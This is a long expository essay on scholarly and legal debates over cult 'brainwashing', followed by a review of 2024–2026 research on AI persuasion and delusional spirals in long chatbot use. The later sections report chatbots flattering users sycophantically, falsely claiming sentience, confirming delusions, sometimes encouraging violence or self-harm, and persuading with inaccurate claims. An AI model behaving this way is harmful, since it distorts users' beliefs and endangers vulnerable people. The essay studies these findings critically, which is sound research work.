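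His own comparison with battered wives suggests a better measure. He wrote that such women often stay because they overestimate how bad the consequences of leaving would be. Researchers could ask members what they expect to happen if they leave, and ask former members what did happen. A large gap would be evidence that the group had frightened people with false predictions, which a good marriage or an honest monastery has no need to do. The method could not test a prediction such as damnation, the fear that kept Tracy Leal in the Unification Church.

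### Bounded choice

Janja Lalich, Singer's co-author, had spent years in the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist-Leninist group. In *Bounded Choice* (2004) she compared it with Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in California in 1997. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, quote her view that a member's free will "has not been taken away, but it has been restricted and distorted". In her account, the leader's authority, the group's beliefs, its rules and the example of other members together rule out most courses of action. Members can still reason about the few that remain, and Lalich holds them responsible for what they do. Like Zablocki, she thought groups did not typically use brainwashing to recruit.

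Lalich's account helps explain how members could do well on tests of reasoning and still make choices that horrified their families. But upbringing, money and law limit everyone's choices, so her account also needs some measure of how narrow a member's remaining options are. Barker's definition of choice provides a minimum, since it requires a person to foresee at least two possible futures. Barker came close to Lalich's view in the case of Amy, the hijacker. Kent and Lindquist quote a later essay in which Barker wrote that a series of social pressures had arguably controlled Amy's mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree". They take this to mean that Amy had lost nearly all her free will through what others would call brainwashing. Barker did not use that word in that passage, and in the same essay she remarked that members of strict groups often insist they feel freer than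 before they joined.

Ordinary incentives may explain much of why members stay, without assuming that their judgement is damaged. Simmons and Kent (2015), in *An Expansion of the Rational Choice Approach*, attributed commitment to the Children of God in the 1970s and 1980s to a system of rewards, punishments and costs. On this account, members who stay are responding sensibly to incentives, most of which the group controls.

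### Kent and the Rehabilitation Project Force

Several critics of the brainwashing theory had argued that the word fits only where a group locks people up and mistreats them. Kent (1997), in *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, replied that Scientology had run such a programme since January 1974. The programme took in members of the Sea Organization, Scientology's elite staff, whom their superiors considered disloyal, troublesome or unproductive. Kent argued that it was a way to keep members rather than recruit them, and that scholars debating recruitment had overlooked it.

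Much of Kent's description comes from Scientology's own rules, as revised in 1977. Participants wore black or dark blue boiler suits and could not leave the premises. They could move between buildings only with a security guard, and speak to other staff only when silence would have been impolite. By his count, the rules allotted ten hours a day to physical work, five to study or auditing (Scientology's form of counselling, in which participants made confessions) and seven to sleep. Participants received a quarter or half of normal pay. A second programme, for people who made too little progress or found their assignment funny, allowed at most six hours' sleep and gave no pay.

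For the rest, Kent relied on 29 people. He interviewed six who had been through the programme and one who had seen it, and collected documents from 14 other participants and eight other witnesses. Nine accounts of the main programme and two of the harsher one described forcible confinement, and seven people described attempts to escape. David Mayo, a former member, swore in an affidavit that Scientologists had kidnapped him in August 1982 and held him captive for six months. Scientology says that participation is voluntary. In 1996 it described the programme as a second chance for staff it would otherwise dismiss, and said that the working day was eight hours and that graduates attest to the programme's benefits. Kent reports that participants had to write or sign a statement praising the programme before they could complete it.

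The rules are the best evidence because Scientology wrote them and they explicitly restrict movement. The accounts of force come from former members, some in sworn statements for lawsuits. Kent chose not to interview current members who had been through the programme because he thought they would suffer for any criticism. His sources therefore cannot show how often the programme restored commitment, since the people whose commitment it restored were still inside. If Scientology's account is right and people chose ten hours of labour over dismissal, the programme is a good example of high exit costs. If the former members are right, many participants were captives, and Schein's original model already covers them.

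The sociologist Lorne Dawson answered Kent in 2001. He accused Kent of prejudice and of trying to encourage legal restrictions on minority religions, and said that for some of his own purposes it did not matter whether Kent's facts were true. Kent and Lindquist, defending Kent's work, object that Dawson never examined the evidence. They answer his complaint about reliance on former members by listing nine types of source, but seven of these, including affidavits, newspapers and internet postings, were ways that former members' accounts had reached Kent. They also say that none of the people Kent interviewed had gone through deprogramming or exit counselling, which is a good point because it removes the usual explanation for why former members talk about brainwashing.

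### Anthony's reply to Zablocki

Dick Anthony had advised lawyers defending the Unification Church, Scientology and other groups against brainwashing claims, and had consulted for the prosecution in Fishman. In 2001 he published a 103-page critique of Zablocki, which Zablocki later answered point by point. Anthony first objected that the theory could not be falsified. He said that Zablocki had given no criteria for distinguishing the three phases from other religious training, or for deciding when a member's commitment had become involuntary. As a minimum test, he proposed checking whether totalist groups lose fewer members than other groups, and whether their members consciously want to leave but find it very hard.

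Zablocki replied that turnover was the wrong measure, because a group can lose most of its recruits and still have a stable core. He was right about overall turnover, but his theory does imply that members who have completed the process should leave less often than members of equal standing who have not. A list of members' joining and leaving dates could test this if it also showed who had completed the training. Barker's workshop figures show why the comparison is necessary. Joiners left faster in the first year than in the second. Rising exit costs would produce that pattern, but so would doubters leaving early and convinced members staying.

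Anthony also thought Zablocki was reviving the prison model under a new name. He argued that every brainwashing theory depends on distinguishing involuntary from voluntary conduct, and that Zablocki avoided saying so through "tactical ambiguity". About a third of the points Zablocki identified in the critique concerned free will. Zablocki answered that he had never claimed anyone lost it, and that he used "free" as an economist would, to mean free of costs that others impose. He accused Anthony of confusing "unable to leave" with "find it very difficult to leave".

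Zablocki's writing gives Anthony some support. In 1998 Zablocki wrote that chronic battering can wear down a woman's "capacity to make independent decisions about leaving", and that he saw no significant difference between her situation and that of an abused cult member. If a group has only made the consequences of leaving worse, a member can still weigh them. But a member whose capacity to decide has worn down has impaired judgement, one of the things Singer had alleged. Hyper credulity is also a failure to weigh what one hears, so the theory makes claims about both exit costs and impaired judgement. Researchers can test judgement, so this does not make the theory unscientific, but evidence of high exit costs would confirm only part of it.

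Anthony's appeal to the original prison studies also has some force. Zablocki said his theory would stand even if Lifton and Schein had never done their research, but his second hypothesis predicts a process similar to the one they described, and he took its detailed steps from Lifton. Those studies found much compliance and very little lasting conversion, even though the captors had powers that no commune has. Zablocki could reply that he claimed only obedience, not conversion, but he also claimed that the obedience outlasts the training, and the released prisoners are poor evidence for that.

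David Bromley asked how groups with such different origins and leaders could all have discovered the same technique at about the same time. Zablocki answered that the methods seem to come "fairly intuitively" to charismatic leaders. This is plausible, since armies and monasteries have also arrived at isolation, confession and a new identity, but it makes brainwashing look less like a special technique. Zablocki accepted this, calling brainwashing ethically neutral and an extreme form of ordinary persuasion. Even if researchers confirmed all twelve hypotheses, they would show only that some members had come to fear leaving and to obey without question, not that anyone had wronged them.

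Zablocki's 2005 rebuttal divided the critique into 98 propositions. He checked whether each one disputed something, was relevant to his theory and was correct, and concluded that none met all three criteria. The largest group, 27, consisted of relevant objections that he judged incorrect. He was assessing criticism of his own work, so the tally proves little. Some of his answers are persuasive, such as his point that citing Singer did not commit him to her theory.

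### Where *Misunderstanding Cults* left the two sides

Both chapters appeared in *Misunderstanding Cults* (2001), which Zablocki edited with Anthony's collaborator Thomas Robbins. The editors hoped to restore a moderate position between scholars who feared repression by the state and scholars who feared exploitation by leaders. Several people who had agreed to contribute, including James Richardson, withdrew before publication. Kent and Dawson were the only contributors who replied directly to each other. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge complained in a review that no paper in the book used quantitative data or formally tested a theory.

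Neither side changed its position much afterwards. Anthony and Robbins wrote in 2004 that research had conclusively disproved the brainwashing theory wherever anyone had tested it. Zablocki had already accused the majority of declaring victory too early. The evidence supports him on that narrow point, because the counts of recruits did not test a theory about the few who stay, but he was no closer to showing that his own theory was true. In his first article he had said he was not claiming to have evidence that brainwashing was the best explanation of commitment.

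One of his studies did address whether to believe former members, a question both sides cared about. According to Kent and Lindquist, he compared 176 current members of new religious communities, 105 former members and 109 people from non-religious communes, and found the former members' answers no less consistent than those of the other two groups. Kent and Lindquist treat this as support for the accuracy of former members' accounts. Consistent answers are less likely to be careless or invented, but they can still be mistaken.

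Kent and Lindquist blame the stalemate on sociology's lack of agreed standards for settling disputes, and they note that many participants had personal reasons to care. Lalich had belonged to a political group that she came to regard as a cult. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, and Robbins had been involved in the same movement. Money was another source of distrust. Allen reports that the sociologist Jeffrey Hadden suggested in a December 1989 memo that the Unification Church and other groups help fund research and a legal resource centre, partly to counter organisations such as the Cult Awareness Network. Hadden attached Barker's and Bromley's names to the memo without their consent.

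Defenders of the concept also point to the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual. Under "other specified dissociative disorder", it describes people who may show "prolonged changes in, or conscious questioning of, their identity" after intense coercive persuasion. Its examples of such persuasion include brainwashing, torture, long political imprisonment and recruitment by sects or terrorist organisations.

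The entry shows that psychiatrists recognise such patients, and it would have answered one of the objections in Katz, where the experts could not match the members' symptoms to any recognised category. It has little bearing on how often religious groups cause the condition. It belongs to a residual category for dissociative symptoms that do not meet the full criteria for a named disorder, and it includes no test for when persuasion counts as coercive. It also lists victims of state torture with people recruited by sects, with no indication of whether the two groups respond alike. Contented membership of a strict group is not a symptom, and a clinician using the entry must already know, or accept from the patient, that coercive persuasion took place.

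### The French laws

French legislators acted while scholars still disagreed. Members of the Order of the Solar Temple, a small apocalyptic group, died in murders and suicides in Switzerland, Canada and France between 1994 and 1997. An early version of the bill that followed would have created an offence of mental manipulation. After churches and lawyers protested, parliament instead passed a law on 12 June 2001 that widened the existing offence of abusing another person's weakness.

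Article 223-15-2 of the French Penal Code protects minors and people whose vulnerability, through age, illness, disability or pregnancy, is obvious or known to the offender. The 2001 law added anyone "in a state of psychological or physical subjection" that results from serious or repeated pressure, or from "techniques apt to alter their judgement". It is a crime to fraudulently abuse that state to lead the person to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harms them. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a €375,000 fine, or five years and €750,000 for the leader of a group whose activities create, maintain or exploit such subjection.

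In 2004 a court in Nantes convicted Arnaud Mussy, the leader of a small apocalyptic group called Néo-Phare, after a follower killed himself. Mussy received a suspended sentence. The case suited the statute because the harm was beyond dispute and the court did not have to find that his doctrine was false.

A law of 10 May 2024 went further by adding Article 223-15-3, which punishes placing or maintaining a person in a state of psychological or physical subjection and uses the same description of pressure and techniques. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the offender exploited that state. They must still prove harm, either a seriously harmful act or omission, as before, or a serious deterioration in the person's physical or mental health. The word "maintaining" brings the law close to the theories of staying, because it covers someone who joined with full knowledge and whose subjection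 a leader later prolonged.

Introvigne has argued that "psychological subjection" is brainwashing under another name. The description of methods is loose enough to cover a silent retreat, a fast or a course of psychotherapy, since any of these might alter someone's judgement. Italy once had a similar offence, called *plagio*, which punished anyone who reduced another person to total subjection. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 1981 because nobody could reliably establish when such a state existed. The French offence requires serious harm as well as pressure and subjection. But deciding what counts as harm can raise questions of faith. A judge who finds that a convert was seriously harmed by giving her savings to a convent is also judging the value of a vow of poverty.

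### Japan after the death of Shinzo Abe

On 8 July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami shot and killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe. He told police that his mother's donations to the Unification Church had ruined the family, and that he believed Abe had ties to the church. On 10 December 2022 Japan's parliament passed a law on soliciting donations. Lawyers for former members wanted it to forbid taking money from people under mind control. The government considered mind control too hard to define, and the law's main prohibitions cover fundraisers' actions.

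Fundraisers may not cause a donor distress by refusing to leave, by stopping the donor from leaving, or by taking the donor, without first mentioning the donation, to a place that is hard to leave. They may not use threats to stop someone consulting others, or exploit romantic feelings. They may not exploit a person's anxiety by claiming, through spiritual powers that nobody can verify, that a donation is essential to avert a grave misfortune. A separate article bans telling people to borrow money or sell their home to give. Donors who gave because of the listed acts can cancel the gift. An organisation that defies a government order to stop can face criminal penalties.

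The wording about the mind remains only in a weaker duty of care, under which organisations must be careful not to suppress a person's free will so much that the person finds it hard to judge properly whether to give. Breaking this duty is not a crime, but the government can recommend changes and publish the organisation's name.

In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court invalidated a promise by an elderly woman never to ask the Unification Church to return the more than 100 million yen she had given it. The court sent her family's claim back to a lower court. David Molko's opponents had made an argument similar to the church's, that he had ratified its deception by staying after he learned the truth. The Japanese judges would not accept a ratification that the church had obtained while the woman was still under its influence.

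The government also asked a court to dissolve the church on 13 October 2023. Japan's Religious Corporations Act allows this when a religious corporation has broken the law and thereby clearly and substantially harmed public welfare. Courts had used the power against Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and against a temple whose leaders had committed fraud. Both cases involved crimes. No court had convicted the Unification Church's leaders of anything comparable, and the ministry relied on civil judgments over donations. In a related dispute over a fine, the Supreme Court held on 3 March 2025 that breaking the law under the Act includes civil wrongs.

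The Tokyo District Court ordered the church's dissolution on 25 March 2025. It found that members' fundraising had harmed more than 1,500 people, who had lost about 20 billion yen, and that the church had not done enough to stop it after promising reforms in 2009. The order removes the church's legal personality and tax privileges but does not forbid anyone to believe or worship. The church appealed to the Tokyo High Court. A dissolution order takes effect once a high court upholds it, even if the organisation then appeals to the Supreme Court.

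### Method, state of mind or harm

| Law | Method | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2001 | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques apt to alter judgement | Subjection, which the offender exploits | A seriously harmful act or omission |
| France, 2024 | The same | Subjection, which the offender creates or maintains | The same, or serious damage to health |
| Japan, donations, 2022 | Listed acts, such as stopping a donor from leaving | Distress that the act caused | No separate test |
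| Japan, dissolution | Breaches of law, including civil wrongs | No test | Clear and substantial harm to public welfare |

Critics in the United States had objected to such laws in principle long before 2024. Robbins argues in *Constructing cultist mind control* that the claim of coercion neutralises an appeal to religious freedom, because it implies that members never freely chose their religion. Once officials accept the claim, they can treat a believer's protests as another symptom. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, argue that if the extreme version of the theory fails, only a conflict over values remains, which the First Amendment forbids the state to regulate. They point out that religions have long taught converts to give up a false self for a true one, and that opponents of cults make the same distinction but call the convert's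 new self the false one.

This objection is strongest against a test of a person's state of mind and weakest against the Japanese dissolution case, where the court could rely on unlawful fundraising and the sums people lost. But Anthony and Robbins leave too little room between total mental control and a mere difference of values. A fundraiser who won't let a donor go home has done something wrong, whatever one thinks of the donor's religion. The Japanese ban on spiritual threats is a harder case. The California Supreme Court treated threats of divine retribution as protected religious speech when it rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment. In Japan, a fundraiser who plays on someone's fear of such retribution may have to return the money, even if the fundraiser sincerely believes the threat.

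## Experiments on persuasion by AI and records of long chatbot use, 2024 to 2026

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce replies in ordinary language. To study persuasion, an experimenter can instruct a chatbot to argue for a position, randomly assign some participants to talk with it and others to have a harmless chat, and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Researchers can make this comparison thousands of times because a chatbot costs little to run and a conversation with it takes minutes. Nobody ever ran a similar experiment on Unification Church workshops, with people randomly assigned to attend one or spend the weekend elsewhere.

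Experiments on persuasion by AI can show that a conversation caused a change, but the conversations have been short and mostly about public policy. To study chatbot use that lasts for months, researchers rely mainly on transcripts, which show what happened to particular people but have no control group.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

The largest experiments come from a team at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The participants were crowd-workers who could stop after two exchanges and still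 be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The researchers compared participants' opinions after the conversations with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. An earlier GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers followed up with people from the first experiment a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift remained.

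The researchers also tried to make the chatbot more persuasive. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's view. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's politics or reasons for their view, added 0.4 points on average, which counts against the popular fear that an AI would persuade people by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses.

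The 2025 results leave open whether a skilled human would have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a persuader. The researchers compared them with people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic. The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

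| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd-workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions they used more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Some of them would have answered differently when asked again anyway, so the difference between the AI and human figures is more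 informative than the 48 percent alone.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Many could probably guess, since the AI sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The debaters and canvassers also had to type to strangers with copying and pasting switched off, which is not how either group normally works. The result therefore applies to written argument, and someone the listener knows and trusts might be much more persuasive.

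In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Their conversations added nearly 7p to the average gift, while those with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added 21p. Giving away money is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, though the amounts were small.

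In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their policy views, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not the follow-up. However, they had little reason to favour its results, which make their headline finding less alarming.

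Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues estimated that persuasion by chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter, against $100 for traditional methods. In their first experiment, 5,150 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy, or talked to a chatbot that argued for it. One version of the chatbot posed as a human and another said it was an AI. The teacher and both chatbots shifted opinion by about the same amount, and their effects still did not differ five weeks later. A second experiment on three other issues found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human.

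The two studies set up the contest differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 2026 defeat of the debaters. Chen's team tested an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the teacher used a prepared video instead of typing. The cost estimate also depends on voters agreeing to talk to the chatbot. Chen and his co-authors found that traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more effectively, because few voters will argue with a campaign's chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier studies rarely tested chatbots directly against real campaign advertisements.

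Sceptics about AI persuasion argue that changing anyone's mind in one sitting is hard for humans and machines alike. Many popular claims about manipulation have held up poorly. The man who claimed in 1957 that hidden messages in a cinema had increased Coca-Cola sales later admitted he had made it up. People who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one afterwards, but meta-analyses find that this "foot-in-the-door" technique explains only two or three percent of the variation in whether people comply. These sceptics think AI uses the old techniques more consistently and cheaply, and that the greater danger is that people come to depend on a chatbot they talk to every day.

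The September 2026 follow-up supports the sceptics about single conversations, since six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared. But the initial shift of nearly 13 points from 15 minutes of typing is large for political persuasion, and it would matter if it came the day before a vote.

None of these experiments measured a commitment that went against the person's earlier values. Most participants had no reason to hold their policy views very deeply, and nobody asked them to give up a friend, a job or a faith for them. Nobody joined a group either, so the experiments produced no result comparable to Barker's finding that about a tenth of workshop guests joined the Unification Church.

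### Records of long use

In 2025 journalists began to describe people who had come to believe, over weeks of talking to a chatbot, that they had made a great discovery or woken a conscious machine. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 such users, mostly through a survey and a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, greatly understates the material by describing it as 19 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a minority of long conversations must account for most of the messages.

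The researchers defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behavior and had a Google model apply them to every message. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent. About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine users had developed theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that he had to kill its employees. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

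Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in about 17 percent of these cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged or helped the user, 17 percent in one passage and 33 percent in others. Users also sent 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged them or pointed to help in 56 percent of these cases and encouraged self-harm in about 10 percent. Two of the researchers read every message labelled as suicidal or violent and kept only those they agreed on.

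The rest of the labelling is less reliable. On a sample of 560 messages, the Google model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. Agreement was barely better than chance on the label for the chatbot misrepresenting its own abilities. The totals are reliable enough to show broadly what these conversations contained, but small differences between labels mean little.

Unlike the interviews on which Singer and Lifton relied, transcripts record what each side said at the time, so later regret or a later adviser cannot have changed them. Journalists had also checked some of the real-life events described in them. But the users had come forward because they thought a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The 19 logs therefore show what a harmful spiral can look like but can't be used to estimate how many users enter one.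 Most of the users had no medical record in the study, so nobody can say how many were already becoming ill. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of a large body of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful part.

For *DelusionEval* (2026), researchers had newer models continue 677 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, then checked the replies for 16 of the labels. They found that current chatbots still behave in the ways that accompanied the original spirals. Because no person responds to the models' replies, the test can show that a model would feed a delusion but not that anyone would come to believe it.

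In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, randomly sampled from one week in December 2025, rather than starting from people who had reported harm. The study came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, with co-authors at the University of Toronto and a research group called ACS. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly rated the potential for such harm, on a scale from none to severe.

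| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirmed a delusion or made up information; 0.076% of conversations | 0.048%, about 720 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically left moral judgement to the AI; between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user left many decisions in different areas of life to the AI; between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018%, about 270 conversations |

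Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential for harm varied by topic, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1 percent of those on software. The researchers calculated that, at a hundred million conversations a day, even the rate for severe distortion of beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. In some cases where the harm seemed to have happened, users had sent messages that the AI had written for them and later told it that the words had not really been theirs.

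The empty cell in the table concerns the harm closest to what parents meant by brainwashing, and the method was poorly suited to finding it. Sharma and colleagues identified distorted judgements and actions by looking for signs such as regret or resentment. A user whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, and one who regretted the change later might never tell the chatbot. They acknowledge that their figures are probably lower bounds. They also could not follow one person from week to week, because they studied single conversations.

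Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Its own models did the screening and the rating, and the researchers validated the rating by showing that more than 95 percent of labels fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a severe case labelled moderate counts as a match. The company did, however, publish findings that were unfavourable to it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this increase came from a change in the model, the users or the kind of person who sends feedback.

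*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led article in Nature Mental Health, cites two studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mostly among a subset of very isolated people. One was a four-week trial with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, such as text or voice, and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. Those who used it more did worse whatever type they had. The trial cannot show that heavier use was the cause, because lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

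Moore and colleagues cite a trial of chatbot therapy in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. Repeated conversations can therefore change how people feel over weeks, at least when they want to change and the designers are trying to help them. The trial did not test whether a chatbot could give someone a lasting belief or loyalty that they would earlier have rejected, and none of these researchers compared long chatbot use with life in an intensive human group.

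### Proposed mechanisms

The best-supported explanation for the short experiments' results is that AI persuades people by supplying a lot of information very quickly. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight strategies. Models instructed to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply instructed to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a method that relies on careful listening, both did worse than the simple instruction.

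The 2026 team then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, like the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed people's views.

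This is strong evidence that volume matters, because the advantage went away when the researchers deliberately changed it. It is weaker evidence about why, because they changed length and speed together. A person who gets 294 words at once may learn more, be too busy reading to think of objections, or take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seemed to matter little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 data, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

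The most common explanation for the long spirals is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them. Researchers have good reason to think chatbots learn it in training, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The thumbs-up ratings in the Anthropic study fit this account. Sharma and colleagues also found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, well ahead of inventing falsehoods. For example, Claude told some users who feared surveillance that their suspicions were confirmed.

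Showing that flattery changes beliefs is harder. Moore and colleagues found flattery in most of the chatbot messages to the 19 users they studied, but chatbots also flatter plenty of people who never become deluded, and the researchers had no logs from such people for comparison. Dohnány and colleagues cite research by Steve Rathje and others in which sycophantic AI made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. This suggests that flattery hardens views people already hold, whereas the persuasion experiments mostly tested whether AI could move people towards a position the researchers had chosen.

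Mirroring goes further than flattery. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, describe a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, adopts some of it. The user takes the reply as independent confirmation from a knowledgeable source and states the suspicion more strongly, which shapes the next reply. The article's title refers to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

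The researchers tested it by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each about a troubling event at work. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the simulated employee how paranoid to be and had given the chatbot one of six styles of responding, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation shows that two language models can escalate together, but it is weak evidence about humans, who have memories, jobs and other people to ask. The researchers describe much of their proposal as speculative.

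Logs of real conversations partly support the loop. When a user in Moore's study expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Sharma and colleagues found that users in the distorted conversations were usually active partners who looked for confirmation and built on it. That fits the loop, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which the distortion comes almost entirely from the user and the chatbot just goes along. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary how readily the chatbot agrees and see whether users' beliefs change with it.

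Constant availability has the least evidence behind it, although it is the most obvious difference between a chatbot and a human adviser. A chatbot answers at any hour and will discuss the same subject indefinitely, and a user who dislikes its manner can start a new conversation. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this may draw socially anxious people away from friends who would have questioned their ideas. Some users in Moore's study exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people in love with a chatbot will talk to it for longer anyway, so the affection was not necessarily a tactic that kept them talking.

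Availability could matter most by offsetting the fading found in the 2026 follow-up. Less than two points of one conversation's effect remained after ten months, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may renew the effect before it fades. Later conversations may instead add little to the first. The policy experiments cannot show which is right, because participants who returned for more sessions within a study discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future experiments.

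## Whether the evidence on religious recruitment carries over to AI

Most experiments on persuasion by AI stop after one conversation, so anyone who wants to predict the effect of a year of conversations has to reason from other evidence. The counts of Unification Church recruits are an obvious place to look, because the church controlled its guests far more closely than a chatbot controls its users. They suggest a reassuring argument:

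1. Practised recruiters kept people under near-total control for weeks.
2. Few of those people became lasting members.
3. A chatbot has much less control, since its users live at home and can close it at any time.
4. A persuader with less control wins over fewer people.
5. A chatbot will therefore hardly ever override anyone's agreement.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects chatbots to convert whoever talks to them. It is much weaker as a guarantee that chatbots will do little harm, because most of its steps are only partly true.

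### What the workshops measured

The low joining rate mostly reflects the effect of a weekend, because hardly any guests experienced weeks of control. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, most guests left after the first two days, and those who continued already liked the group more and accepted more of its creed. Lifton's prisoners are better evidence that long control converts few people, but they went home afterwards to people who disagreed with their captors, whereas someone who ends a conversation with a chatbot can start another the next evening.

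The church kept few recruits, but a persuader doesn't always need to keep them. David Molko would count as a recruit the church failed to keep, but he had given it $6,000 before deprogrammers reached him. A company that wanted its users' money or votes would need their agreement to last only until they paid or voted.

The church also asked a lot of its recruits. Joining could mean giving up a career to sell flowers and, as Barker notes, being prepared to marry a stranger who might not speak the same language. More people would presumably agree to a monthly donation. A persuader who asks for less can expect to win over a larger share of people than the church did, although each agreement would matter less and be easier to undo.

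For most people, a chatbot has less control than a religious recruiter. It does not set their timetable, choose their company or hold their luggage, and they can check what it says with a friend or a search engine within a minute. The five guests at Barrytown had to meet before dawn to compare impressions, while a chatbot user can do so with anyone at any time.

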